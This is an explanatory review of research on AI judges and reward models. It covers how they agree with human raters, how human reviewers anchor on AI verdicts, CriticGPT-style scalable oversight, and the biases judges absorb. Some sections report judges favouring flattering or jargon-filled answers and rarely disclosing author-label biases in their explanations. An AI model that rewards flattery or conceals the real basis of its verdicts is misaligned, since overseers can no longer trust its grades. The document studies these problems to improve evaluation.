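AI judges can still seem to agree with human raters more than the raters agree with each other on the most disputed items, but this may come from how researchers select those items. An item counts as disputed because its raters gave different scores, so agreement among them is bound to be low. The judge's scores aren't used in the selection, so its agreement with the raters isn't lowered in the same way. To test this explanation, He and colleagues put a human rater in the judge's place and selected the disputed items using only the remaining raters' scores. On the content of code summaries,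 this person showed the same apparent advantage over the other raters as GPT-4 Turbo had.

He and colleagues also tried three much newer judges, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, but none was consistently better than the older ones. This is surprising, given how much language models have improved at programming. On a matter of taste, a more capable model may have no way of knowing which of several reasonable opinions the raters held. That can't fully explain the result, because human raters faced the same difficulty and still matched each other better than the AI judges matched them.

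### When several ratings are reasonable

Even a single rater may find two ratings reasonable but have to choose one. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this forced choice can lead researchers to pick the wrong AI judge.

Suppose a website wants to remove every comment that a reader could reasonably find toxic, and tests two AI judges on 100 comments. Sixty are harmless, ten are clearly toxic, and the other 30 are sarcastic and could be read either way. Human raters have to answer "yes" or "no" to whether each comment is toxic, and they all answer "no" for the sarcastic ones. If they could give every answer they considered reasonable, they would answer both "yes" and "no" for those 30.

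| Comments marked toxic | Human raters | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|---|
| When only one answer is allowed | 10 | 40 | 10 |
| When all reasonable answers are allowed | 40 | 40 | 10 |

With one answer allowed, judge B agrees with the raters on all 100 comments and judge A on only 70, so the website picks judge B. But judge B misses the second reading of the sarcastic comments and lets through 30 comments the website wanted to remove. Judge A would have caught all 30 if the website had asked it for every reasonable answer.

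The mistake can't be detected from the yes-or-no ratings, because a firm "no" looks the same as a "no" from someone who also thought "yes" was reasonable. Guerdan and colleagues prove that such ratings can't be used to recover the full set of reasonable answers unless the options cover every case. Their simplest remedy is to add a "maybe" option and tell raters to choose it whenever both answers are reasonable.

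In a test of nine commercial judges on 11 rating tasks, choosing a judge by its agreement with single-answer ratings led to results up to 31% worse than choosing it by its agreement with the full sets of reasonable answers. In an earlier version of the experiment, with eight judges, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first at rating toxicity when raters could give only one answer. Mistral Small ranked second to last by that measure, but first when all reasonable answers counted.

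These results depend on assumptions about which other answers the human raters would have accepted, because the existing datasets recorded only one answer per item from each rater. Guerdan and colleagues simulated a range of possibilities, and the usual way of choosing a judge did worse the more often raters had a second answer in mind. The experiments therefore show how badly the choice of judge can go wrong, but not how often it does. Researchers can check their own case with fairly little extra rating. In the simulations, collecting both a single answer and all acceptable answers for 100 items worked almost as well as having all acceptable answers for every item.

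### Where AI judges do well

AI judges tend to be most accurate when the question is concrete. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) used GPT-5.6 Sol to mark whether four models had recalled obscure facts. The judge gave the same mark as graduate annotators 90% to 93% of the time, with kappas between 0.82 and 0.88. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) tested 54 judges on material where the average kappa between human raters was 0.80, and classed 27 of the judges as matching human performance. Another nine correlated highly with human ratings but failed the kappa test, which can happen when a judge is consistently too strict or too generous.

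Some evidence suggests that AI judges can match experts on harder questions too. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), GPT-5.5 and human experts compared ten pairs of AI-written research reports, with five experts for each pair. GPT-5.5 agreed with an individual expert 68% of the time, more often than two experts agreed with each other, though with so few pairs the true rate could be anywhere from 54% to 80%. It agreed with the majority of experts on eight of the ten pairs. As in the MT-Bench study, comparing a judge's agreement with experts to the experts' agreement with each other favours any judge that tends to agree with the majority.

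AI judges can also be more consistent than a group of people. Feng and colleagues showed pairs of answers in both orders, and on the hard pairs Gemini 2.5 Pro gave conflicting verdicts less often than human raters did. On the easy pairs, it gave conflicting verdicts 7% of the time, compared with 15% for human raters. A different person judged each order, so the human figures reflect disagreement between people rather than people changing their minds. The comparison is still useful for a project that would otherwise divide the grading among several raters.

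Human raters have biases too. According to Feng and colleagues, raters can miss small errors in long answers and prefer answers that fit their own false beliefs. SummEval's crowdworkers showed a mild halo effect, in which an overall impression influences every score. Their ratings of different qualities correlated with each other at 0.54 on average, compared with 0.44 for the experts' ratings. Agreement with human raters is therefore an imperfect measure of an AI judge's accuracy, because the raters may be wrong or the judge may share their biases.

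### Why high agreement can still give the wrong ranking

Many researchers mainly want to know which model is better. For that, the direction of a judge's errors can matter more than their number. Suppose people and two AI judges each review 100 answers from model X and 100 from model Y.

| | Accepted from X | Accepted from Y | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 70 | 66 | |
| Judge 1 | 65 | 71 | 95% |
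| Judge 2 | 70 | 66 | 80% |

Judge 1 makes ten mistakes, but it wrongly rejects five answers from X and wrongly accepts five from Y, so it incorrectly ranks Y above X. Judge 2 makes 40 mistakes. For each model, it wrongly rejects ten answers and wrongly accepts ten, so its errors cancel and its ranking is correct.

Biases as large as those Philipp and colleagues measured could easily reverse the ranking of two models. Physicians in their study judged that the best model answered 66% of the questions correctly and the second best 57%. A judge that favoured the second model by 16 points would rank it first.

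Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, tested rankings with data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Five AI judges re-judged 4,000 of these comparisons, which involved nine models. The last column shows how many of the 36 possible pairs of models each judge's ranking put in the same order as the users' ranking.

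| Judge | Kappa with users' votes | Pairs in the same order (of 36) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 34 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 34 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 30 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 30 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 21 |

All the kappas are low, partly because each comparison has only one user's vote, and that user may have unusual taste. Han and Kim cite an analysis by the Arena team in which users agreed with twelve unanimous AI judges only 61% of the time. Much of this disagreement averages out over many comparisons, which is how Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5 could get the ranking almost right. For 22 of the 23 pairs of models with a sizeable gap in the users' votes, 25 verdicts from either judge were enough to identify the users' favourite reliably. Eight of the 23 pairs needed at least 50 human votes.

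Among the pairs where users had a clear favourite, GPT-6 Luna picked a clear winner in 14 and agreed with the users in seven of those. Its errors didn't average out; it favoured Anthropic's models much more than the users did. Claude Opus 5.5 also matched the users less well than the smaller Haiku did, but this doesn't make it a worse judge of quality, since users may vote for a pleasant answer over a more accurate one.

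*MA-Bench* (2026), a test of operational planning, also found modest agreement with human raters but a stable ranking of models. As a judge, Claude Opus 5 had a kappa of 0.34 with a panel of experts, who averaged 0.43 with each other. It ranked the models in nearly the same order as the test's usual judge, GPT-5.6, and gave them all higher scores than GPT-5.6 did, by a similar amount. The ranking therefore seems to depend little on which of these two judges is used, but both could share a preference that the experts don't have.

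A more direct check compares the judge's scores with human scores for each model separately. *Blind Men and the Elephant* did this for four models and found that the judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored each of them 0.9 to 2.0 percentage points above the human scores. The errors were similar enough that the judge's ranking matched the human ranking.

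## What happens when people review an AI judge's verdicts

Comparing an AI judge with people is only informative if the people judge independently. A team can save effort by showing raters the judge's verdicts and asking them to correct any mistakes. Every score then has a person's approval, but that person might have given a different score without seeing the judge's verdict.

Two psychological effects make reviewers likely to move towards an AI judge's verdict. Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to a suggestion seen before forming one's own judgement. For example, a rater who would have given an essay 5 out of 10 might give it 7 after seeing the judge's 8. Anchoring doesn't require any trust in machines, since a suggestion from another person can have the same effect. Automation bias is the tendency to defer to a machine even when it is wrong.

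### An experiment with suggested labels

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) measured how far people follow an AI's suggestions when they label text. Its 410 crowdworkers produced more than 7,000 annotations. The main experiment used 200 quotes from conversations among New Yorkers about COVID-19 and vaccination. The crowdworkers marked which of 20 themes applied to each quote, such as mistrust of vaccines or the influence of family and friends. Five people labelled each quote, and a theme counted if at least three of them chose it.

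A control group saw no suggestions. Three other groups saw GPT-4's labels. One saw them in a list headed "Suggested tags", another saw the same list with a note that it came from AI, and the third saw them already highlighted on the form. The table shows how many of GPT-4's labels people also chose.

| People who had to choose the label | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
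| At least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

The note about AI made little difference, which suggests that the effect came more from anchoring than from any special trust in machines. Suggestions from the open model Llama 3.1 70B had a somewhat weaker effect, with 65% overlap at the three-person threshold.

The suggestions didn't save time. People took 54 seconds per quote without suggestions and 66 to 79 seconds with GPT-4's, although part of the increase may come from answering an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were. Those who saw suggestions also felt more confident in their answers. They did no worse on simple comprehension checks, so they were probably still reading the quotes.

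GPT-4's suggestions would have changed what a researcher concluded from the conversations. People who didn't see them found only four quotes in which someone based a vaccine decision on data, making reliance on data the rarest of three personal motivations. Among people who saw the suggestions, the count was 19, the same as for wanting to get back to normal.

### Grading a model against its own suggestions

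Schroeder and colleagues also measured the models' accuracy, treating the human labels as correct. They used F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of a model's labels that are correct with the share of the correct labels it found. GPT-4 scored 0.47 on average against the control group's labels and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions as a plain list. GPT-4's labels were the same in both calculations, so the gap came entirely from differences in the human labels.

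Llama's score rose from 0.44 to 0.79 in the same way. For one theme, health education and support from community organisations, GPT-4's score rose from 0.20 to 0.76. A team that collected only reviewed labels would see only the higher figures and might decide the model no longer needed checking.

The higher score may be the right one. People who have to keep 20 themes in mind will miss some, and a suggestion can remind them. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a study of labelling in several languages, describes a model that caught examples the annotators had overlooked, such as an Italian speaker remarking that a dish didn't look vegetarian. GPT-4's labels also matched Llama's (0.62) better than they matched those of unaided people. Both models may have found themes that people missed, or they may have misread the themes in the same way. Settling this would take careful labels from experts who had seen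 neither model's answers, because the reviewed labels depend on the suggestions.

The effect may be smaller in other settings. Schroeder and colleagues used crowdworkers with no special knowledge of the subject, and the themes were open to interpretation, so people often disagreed even without suggestions. The study also used old models, including a version of GPT-4 from late 2023. And the crowdworkers labelled what people had said, whereas people reviewing an AI judge's verdicts check grades of an AI system's output.

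### Experts reviewing an AI judge's scores

In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) ran an experiment much closer to that kind of review, using an AI judge built on Gemini 3 Flash to score teaching videos. Twelve people with teaching experience first rated 12 videos blind, scoring each from 1 to 5 on ten qualities such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw the judge's scores and reasons, marked how far they agreed, and could change their own scores. Dong and colleagues had replaced some of the judge's scores with wrong ones, at least two points away from the originals. They warned the raters that the judge could make mistakes, but didn't mention the planted errors.

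The raters flagged 44% of the planted errors and wrongly flagged 10% of the accurate scores. They flagged 55% of four-point errors but only 29% of two-point errors. They were also better at spotting undeserved praise than undeserved criticism.

Although the raters missed more than half of the errors, they rarely copied them. They changed their own score in 21% of the cases with a planted error, and only 17% of those changes moved towards the wrong score. The raters had already committed to a score, which probably protected them. It may also have limited how much they gained from the judge. When the judge was right, they changed only 17% of their ratings, although many of those ratings would have needed no change.

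The judge did catch a mistake in an explanation that all 12 raters had accepted. The narrator of a video on meiosis says that DNA replicates during the first stage of cell division, but it replicates beforehand.

The raters' average error fell from 0.87 points to 0.73 after they saw the judge's scores. But Dong and colleagues measured error against reference scores from a researcher who had also read the judge's comments, which is a milder form of the circularity in Schroeder and colleagues' experiment. Measured against averages of the raters' own blind scores, the improvement was about 0.1 points. No group rated the videos twice without AI, so some of the gain could have come from rating them a second time.

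Dong and colleagues also found that the raters agreed with each other more after seeing the judge's scores, and they count this as independent evidence that the judge helped. But people who see the same suggestion tend to agree with each other whether or not the suggestion is right. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) gives a small example in which four reviewers who worked from the same AI-written critique gave ratings of 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the original conference ratings were 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four ratings are too few to show an effect, but a journal editor would probably want to know that one reviewer gave the work a 3.

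### When AI criticism helps people find errors

Several experiments have found that AI help makes people better evaluators. The best known is from OpenAI, which trained a version of GPT-4 called CriticGPT to write comments on mistakes in ChatGPT's code. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024) paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code and recorded each bug, so they had a known answer for each piece of code, which Schroeder and colleagues didn't have.

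Other contractors then reviewed the code. They typically had five years of experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each review, but they caught far fewer of the inserted bugs than CriticGPT did. Some reviewers started from CriticGPT's comments, which they could delete, edit or add to. On code with bugs that earlier reviewers had found, these reviews covered the serious problems much more fully than reviews by people working alone. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) reports that people with CriticGPT's help outperformed those without it 60% of the time.

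The contractors in these teams helped mainly by removing false alarms. The teams' reviews were no more complete than CriticGPT's own, but they contained fewer imaginary bugs and trivial complaints. They still contained more of these than reviews by people working alone, so the contractors had left some of CriticGPT's mistakes in.

McAleese and colleagues also tried CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called "flawless". When CriticGPT reported a problem, a person who read its critique agreed 24% of the time that the answer deserved a much lower rating. Without critiques, a second rater marked down "flawless" answers this severely only 6% of the time. The comparison may overstate how useful CriticGPT was to raters, because the 24% covers only answers in which it had reported a problem. Some raters may also have deferred to the critique. Still, this was an efficient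 way to find answers that deserved a second look.

These results are from 2024 and come from tests with short pieces of code and a model far weaker than those of 2026. Later work found benefits on other tasks. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025), people did worse than AI models when they answered exam questions themselves, but better when they assessed the models' answers. On maths questions, the small model Qwen2.5-7B was right 46% of the time, people who critiqued its answers were right 53% of the time, and people who assessed critiques of the answers were right 56% of the time.

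### What separates help from deference

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, provides the clearest evidence on when AI help leads people to defer to the AI. Crowdworkers checked whether sentences from Gemini's answers were accurate. The researchers built an AI fact-checker that searched the web, quoted evidence, reasoned about it and gave a verdict with a confidence level. It was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for the average person.

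The main experiment used 280 sentences on which the fact-checker was unsure. The fact-checker was right on only about 60% of these, and people working alone did better. Jain and colleagues assigned raters to ten groups of about 70. One group had no help, and the others each saw a different part of the fact-checker's work. The table shows how often three of the groups were right.

| What raters saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
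|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly below 61.5% |

Seeing the reasoning and verdict helped people more than any other kind of help when the fact-checker was right, but hurt them when it was wrong, with no clear overall gain. Seeing only the evidence helped when the fact-checker was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong. Only this kind of help significantly raised overall accuracy, from 69.3% to 73.3%. Seeing opposing arguments, one for "accurate" and one for "inaccurate", neither helped nor hurt.

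A verdict shown alone didn't cause significant over-reliance, but a verdict shown with a confidence level did. This is a concern with AI judges because they often explain their scores. An explanation can make a wrong verdict more persuasive, even though people might expect it to make mistakes easier to catch.

A field experiment on proposals for a global health competition had similar results. *The Narrative AI Advantage*, an early version of the study (2025), describes how 72 experts and 156 volunteer screeners assessed 48 proposals. Some screeners saw only GPT-4's recommendation, some also saw a written rationale, and some had no AI help. According to iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, which appears to cover a later version of the study, the recommendations alone improved people's decisions, while adding an explanation made people follow the AI more without improving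 their decisions.

AI help therefore seems to work best when people can check what it gives them and make the judgement themselves. A reviewer can test whether a bug CriticGPT describes is real, and a fact-checker can read a quotation and decide whether it supports a claim. Someone choosing themes for a quote can't check a suggested theme in this way, so a plausible suggestion is hard to reject.

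Whether people score before or after seeing the judge's verdict probably matters too. Dong and colleagues' raters scored each video before they saw the verdict, and rarely shifted their scores towards the judge's errors. Schroeder and colleagues' crowdworkers saw the suggestions first and usually accepted them. The two experiments differ in many other ways, including the raters' expertise, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from the order. In *WhoSaidIt*, annotators also recorded their own labels before seeing the model's, as a precaution against anchoring.

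People also differ in how easily they defer to AI. According to *Bias in the loop*, a summary of a randomised annotation experiment, participants' attitudes to AI predicted their performance better than any demographic factor. Sceptical participants caught more of the AI's errors, while those who favoured automation relied on the AI too much.

AI assistance that helps beginners can make more practised reviewers less accurate. When Jain and colleagues later returned to the same pool of crowdworkers, the workers' unaided accuracy across all sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. The quoted evidence no longer made a significant difference on the sentences where the fact-checker was unsure, and showing its full output with verdicts and confidence levels made people less accurate than they were on their own.

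### Criteria drift

People also learn what they want from a system by grading its outputs. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, observed this when nine industry practitioners tried EvalGen, a tool for building automatic checks of a language model's output. The model had to pick out well-known people and organisations mentioned in tweets. EvalGen suggested criteria, the practitioners marked some outputs as good or bad, and the tool looked for checks that matched their marks.

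Most of the practitioners were pleased with the suggested criteria, but their criteria changed once they started grading. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift. Sometimes practitioners added a criterion after seeing a new kind of bad output, and sometimes they reinterpreted an existing one. One noticed that the model sometimes turned the hashtag #Nike into the plain name "Nike", and had to decide whether a rule against hashtags should forbid that too. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," this person said.

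A team has to grade some outputs before it knows what criteria to grade by. This is a problem when people write a rubric and an AI judge does all the grading, because people who don't read the outputs won't notice what the rubric is missing. A new model may also fail in ways that the people who wrote the rubric had never seen.

Drift isn't always an improvement. Two practitioners at first rejected any output that included something other than a proper noun, then decided it was enough for most of the items to be proper nouns. They may have realised that the first rule was too strict, or they may have anchored on the outputs and lowered their standards to fit what the model produced.

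Shankar and colleagues watched each person for at most 40 minutes, on a task that wasn't part of their job. They didn't test whether people who stop grading become worse at setting criteria, so this is only a plausible inference. People may also be able to keep learning without grading everything themselves. In a study by Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues (2024), 15 machine learning practitioners who worked with an AI judge refined their criteria as they went, making them more specific to the task and changing some of the judgements.

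### Whether evaluators lose their skills

People who rely on an AI judge for months may also become worse at grading without it. The most cited evidence for such a loss is a 2025 medical study by Budzyń and colleagues in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*. They studied 19 experienced endoscopists, doctors who examine the bowel with a camera, at four centres in Poland that had introduced an AI system for spotting growths.

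Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system arrived with those done without it in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning. The review found no other direct evidence that clinicians lose skills after using AI.

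The study was observational, so something other than AI could have caused the drop. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani noted that the total number of examinations, with and without AI, had nearly doubled after the system arrived. Tired or hurried doctors might miss more. Osmani also doubted that doctors with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggested they might only have changed their habits.

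van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, objected to treating the result as a reason to avoid AI. They distinguish automation bias, an error in a particular decision, from "skill reallocation", in which people gradually practise a task less because a machine does it reliably. In their view, reallocation is harmful only if people lose abilities they need when the machine fails or misleads them, and hospitals can guard against that with regular practice without AI. In their reply, Budzyń and colleagues described their study as a source of hypotheses and called for rigorous trials.

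A later Norwegian trial found no loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before they used AI and 27.2% after they had stopped. Given the uncertainty around that difference, a drop as large as the Polish estimate is unlikely, but a smaller one is possible. Less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had AI, but their results afterwards did not differ significantly from their results before.

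Pedersen and colleagues think the timing may explain the different results. When researchers measured the Polish doctors' work without AI, the doctors were still using it for other patients, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. If they are right, the Polish doctors had fallen into a temporary habit of waiting for the AI's prompts. The studies also counted different kinds of growths, so neither is a direct test of the other.

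It isn't clear that anyone has measured whether people who evaluate AI lose skill. Schroeder, Dong and their colleagues didn't test how well people graded on their own after long use of AI help. Jain and colleagues' crowdworkers became more accurate when working without help. Many in the pool had practised with AI, but the researchers didn't compare them with those who had practised alone. A proper test would have two groups of raters grade blind, give only one group an AI judge for several months, and then have both grade blind again.

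## How training data shapes what a judge prefers

People who see an AI judge's verdict tend to move towards it, so the judge's preferences can end up in human ratings too. Those preferences have three possible sources. The base model may pick up associations from its training text, such as a link between formal English and competence. Developers then train it further on preference data, which are pairs of answers labelled with the one a person or another AI model preferred. The people running an evaluation also write the judging instructions, often with a few worked examples, and these can shift the verdicts without any change to the model.

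A judge might overrate answers with bullet points because good explanations in its base model's training text often had them, because raters tended to pick bulleted answers, or because it is told to look for "clear structure". The verdicts would look the same in each case, so researchers have to change one of these factors and keep the others the same to find the source.

| Suspected source | What to change | What to keep the same |
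|---|---|---|
| Text the base model learned from | The base model | Preference data, instructions, answers |
| Preference data | The preference data | Base model, instructions, answers |
| Judging instructions | The instructions or examples | The finished model, answers |

Outsiders can usually run only the last of these tests on commercial judges, because developers rarely publish the training data. Most evidence on training therefore comes from open models.

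### "Freedom" and "love"

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied what reward models take from their base models. To build a reward model, developers usually start with a language model and train it on preference data to produce a score instead of text. The standard method assumes that the chance of people preferring answer A to answer B depends on the difference between their scores:

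chance that A wins = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If two responses have equal scores, each has a predicted 50% chance of being chosen, and a two-point lead raises that to about 88%. Training adjusts the model until its scores fit the recorded choices. If few of the pairs touch on a subject, training is unlikely to do much to change the base model's existing leaning on it.

In earlier work, Christian's team asked reward models "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each model score every entry in its vocabulary as an answer. A model based on Google's Gemma scored versions of "Love" highest, while one based on Meta's Llama scored versions of "Freedom" highest, even though the same developer had trained both on the same preference data.

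The 2026 study looked for this pattern in ten leading open reward models, four based on Gemma and six on Llama. It used 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst. It also used two lists of words that psychologists had compiled. "Agency" words concern individual goals, such as freedom and success, while "communion" words concern relationships, such as love and family. For the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed for the worst thing.

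Both the Gemma-based and the Llama-based models had more words about relationships (communion) than about individual goals (agency) among their ten top-scoring answers, but the gap was larger for the Gemma-based models. They averaged five communion words and no agency words, compared with 3.7 and 2.3 for the Llama-based models.

Christian and colleagues then found the same split in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B themselves, both in the versions tuned to follow instructions and in the versions without that tuning. To see which answers separated the instruction-tuned models most, they gave each word a score based on its probability under each model:

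score = ½ × (Llama's probability + Gemma's probability) × (log of Llama's probability − log of Gemma's probability)

The last part measures how many times more likely the word is under Llama, and the first part stops very rare words from dominating. If Llama answered "Freedom" 40% of the time and Gemma 1% of the time, the score would be 0.76. A nonsense word with a probability of one in a million under Llama and one in a billion under Gemma has a much bigger ratio but would score only about 0.000003.

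Of about 85,500 vocabulary entries, "Freedom" scored highest and "Love" second lowest, just above a formatting symbol. "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models, which ranged from 1 to 70 billion parameters. The gap generally grew with model size, so using a larger base model is unlikely to remove it.

### How much preference data it takes to narrow the gap

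In the most direct test, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using identical data and settings. With about 77,000 pairs from a public collection called Skywork, the gap between the two models narrowed for about the first third of training, then levelled off without closing. With samples of 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from another collection, the gap narrowed further as the samples grew, and it took roughly 100,000 pairs to largely close it.

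Only the base model differed, which is strong evidence that it caused the gap. The training started from instruction-tuned versions, which their developers had already trained further, but the untuned versions had the same split. This suggests that the split arose in pretraining, when the models learned from large amounts of text. However, the researchers didn't alter that text, so they can't say which parts of it matter or rule out other differences in how Google and Meta built their models.

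Training on about 100,000 pairs isn't always enough to close the gap between base models. A third base model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B, leaned towards communion even more than Gemma did, and its gap with the other two remained after training on that many pairs. On the Skywork data, Qwen's leaning didn't shrink at all.

A striking gap remained between another research group's Llama- and Gemma-based reward models after training on more than 630,000 preference pairs. That group's training method preserves the base model's ability to write text. Preserving this ability may also preserve the base model's values, but Christian and colleagues didn't test this separately.

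It is less clear how much this matters for ordinary grading, where answers are much longer than one word. The team's earlier work found similar patterns in answers of up to nine tokens (words or pieces of words), which is still very short. The study did not test whether a Llama-based judge would prefer an essay praising independence to an equally good one praising family.

### Biases learned from people's choices

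Preference data can also teach a model to reward superficial features that happened to appear in the responses raters chose. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) studied five such features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. They tested four reward models trained on the Skywork data, along with three AI judges: Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

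For each feature, a language model rewrote answers to 100 questions to exaggerate that feature. For example, it might turn a plain answer about the benefits of exercise into one that opens by praising the user's insightful question. The model then rewrote the exaggerated answer into a plain one. Both versions had been rewritten, so the comparison was less likely to pick up side effects of rewriting. Three people compared each pair, and the majority decided which answer was better.

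The study measured how often a model chose the exaggerated answer and how often it disagreed with the human majority. The reward models chose flattering answers about as often as people did, yet disagreed with them on about 41% of the pairs. This is possible because people and a judge can each choose the flattering answer in 50 of 100 pairs without choosing it in the same pairs.

Across the five features, the models disagreed with the majority 39.4% of the time. The reward models disagreed with people on more than half the pairs that tested vagueness or jargon, but on about 15% of those that tested lists, because people liked lists too. The three AI judges chose flattering answers about 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose them about 50% of the time.

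To look for a cause, Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of the Skywork pairs. Raters had chosen the answer with a list 65.5% of the time when only one answer had a list, and the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one had jargon. A reward model can learn from such imbalances to treat lists and jargon as signs of quality. In the rewritten pairs, the five features had an average correlation of −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with the reward models' choices, so the models tended to reward features that people slightly disliked.

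Imbalances in the training data can't be the whole explanation. Jargon had only a small advantage in that data but led to frequent disagreement with people, while lists had a large advantage and led to little disagreement. Some of the preference for jargon may come from the base models, or from other features that often accompany it.

Retraining gives better evidence that preference data matters. Bharadwaj and colleagues added training pairs in which a good plain answer was preferred to a worse answer with one of the features exaggerated. The models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, with the largest drops for vagueness (22.8 percentage points) and jargon (17.1 points). Disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery, because the new data pushed the models too far the other way. Preference data can therefore change a bias without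 a change to the base model, although this doesn't prove that the original data caused the bias.

A comparison of finished reward models also suggests that later training matters. In *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested 18 judges and reward models by adding irrelevant features to pairs of answers. Two reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B picked the better answer in 83.1% and 83.0% of the original pairs. The added features reversed 23.3% of the correct choices in one and 11.4% in the other. Zhou and colleagues attribute the smaller effect to that model's larger and cleaner preference data, but the two models may have differed in other ways.

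These tests can only find biases that someone has thought of. *BiasScope* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) automated the search by having one language model analyse another's mistakes and propose new biases to test, such as a preference for unusual information. It confirmed 48 biases in the smallest Qwen2.5 model tested, 27 in a mid-sized one and 19 in the largest. The counts may be too high, because any increase in the error rate was enough to confirm a bias, and some small increases would happen by chance.

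### How worked examples change the verdicts

Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026), in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, tested the effect of judging instructions alone. Their judge, Llama 3.1 8B, decided whether a model's answers to questions about videos matched the correct answers. Its prompt included four worked examples, each with a "Yes" or "No" verdict. The researchers used the same judge and the same 200 answers from each of two test sets throughout, and changed only the worked examples.

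| Worked examples in the prompt | Answers accepted, first test set | Answers accepted, second test set |
|---|---|---|
| One "Yes", three "No" | 58.0% | 64.0% |
| Two "Yes", two "No" (two versions) | 55.0% and 55.5% | 61.5% and 66.0% |
| Three "Yes", one "No" | 86.0% | 83.0% |
| Human consensus | 56.5% | 63.5% |

When most of the examples were "Yes", the judge became far too lenient. On the first test set, it wrongly accepted 66 answers and wrongly rejected seven. It didn't become stricter when most of the examples were "No". Ahmad and colleagues think the judge already favoured "Yes", so the "No" examples only cancelled that out. But with balanced examples, it accepted about as many answers as people did, which doesn't fit well with a strong preference for "Yes".

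The mostly "Yes" set also contained a different mix of question types, and there was only one such set, so some of the jump could have another cause. A simpler test with a single worked example found a smaller effect in the same direction. The judge is also a small model from 2024, and stronger models may be less affected. Still, a team can balance the examples at no extra expense and without access to the training data.

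Even with balanced examples, the judge made many mistakes. In one version, it wrongly accepted 40 answers and wrongly rejected 42. Its acceptance rate was almost right only because these errors cancelled out.

### Changing who seems to have written the answer

A chatbot that stereotypes people in conversation may not do so when it grades text. Researchers test grading directly by giving the judge the same text and changing only the information about its author.

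In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) tested six judges: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3 235B and Llama 3 70B. The judges compared 100 pairs of factual explanations and 100 pairs of short stories. The researchers gave each answer an invented label, such as "male" or "female", then swapped the labels to see how often the judges' choices followed them.

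Gender labels shifted the choices by no more than 6 percentage points, in no consistent direction. Labelling authors as Black or white also had small, mixed effects. The largest reported shift was 8 points, when Llama 3 favoured stories labelled as having a Black author. Each test used only 100 pairs, so shifts this small could be due to chance.

Labels about education mattered much more than labels about race and gender. Qwen3 favoured stories by "educated" authors by 74 points and Claude 3 Haiku by 65, while GPT-4o's shift was only 8. Most judges also preferred text dated 2025 to text dated 1950. The judges rarely mentioned these labels in their explanations, especially for stories, so reading the explanations wouldn't reveal the bias. One possible reason education mattered more is that developers train models to avoid open prejudice about race and gender but pay less attention to education.

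Zhou and colleagues seem to have found much larger effects of gender and race. They added a sentence such as "I am a woman" or "I am black" to the start of the better answer and counted how many of its correct choices the judge then reversed. DeepSeek-R1 reversed 8.9% in the gender test and 13.7% in the race test. One reward model reversed 33.5% and 55.0%, respectively.

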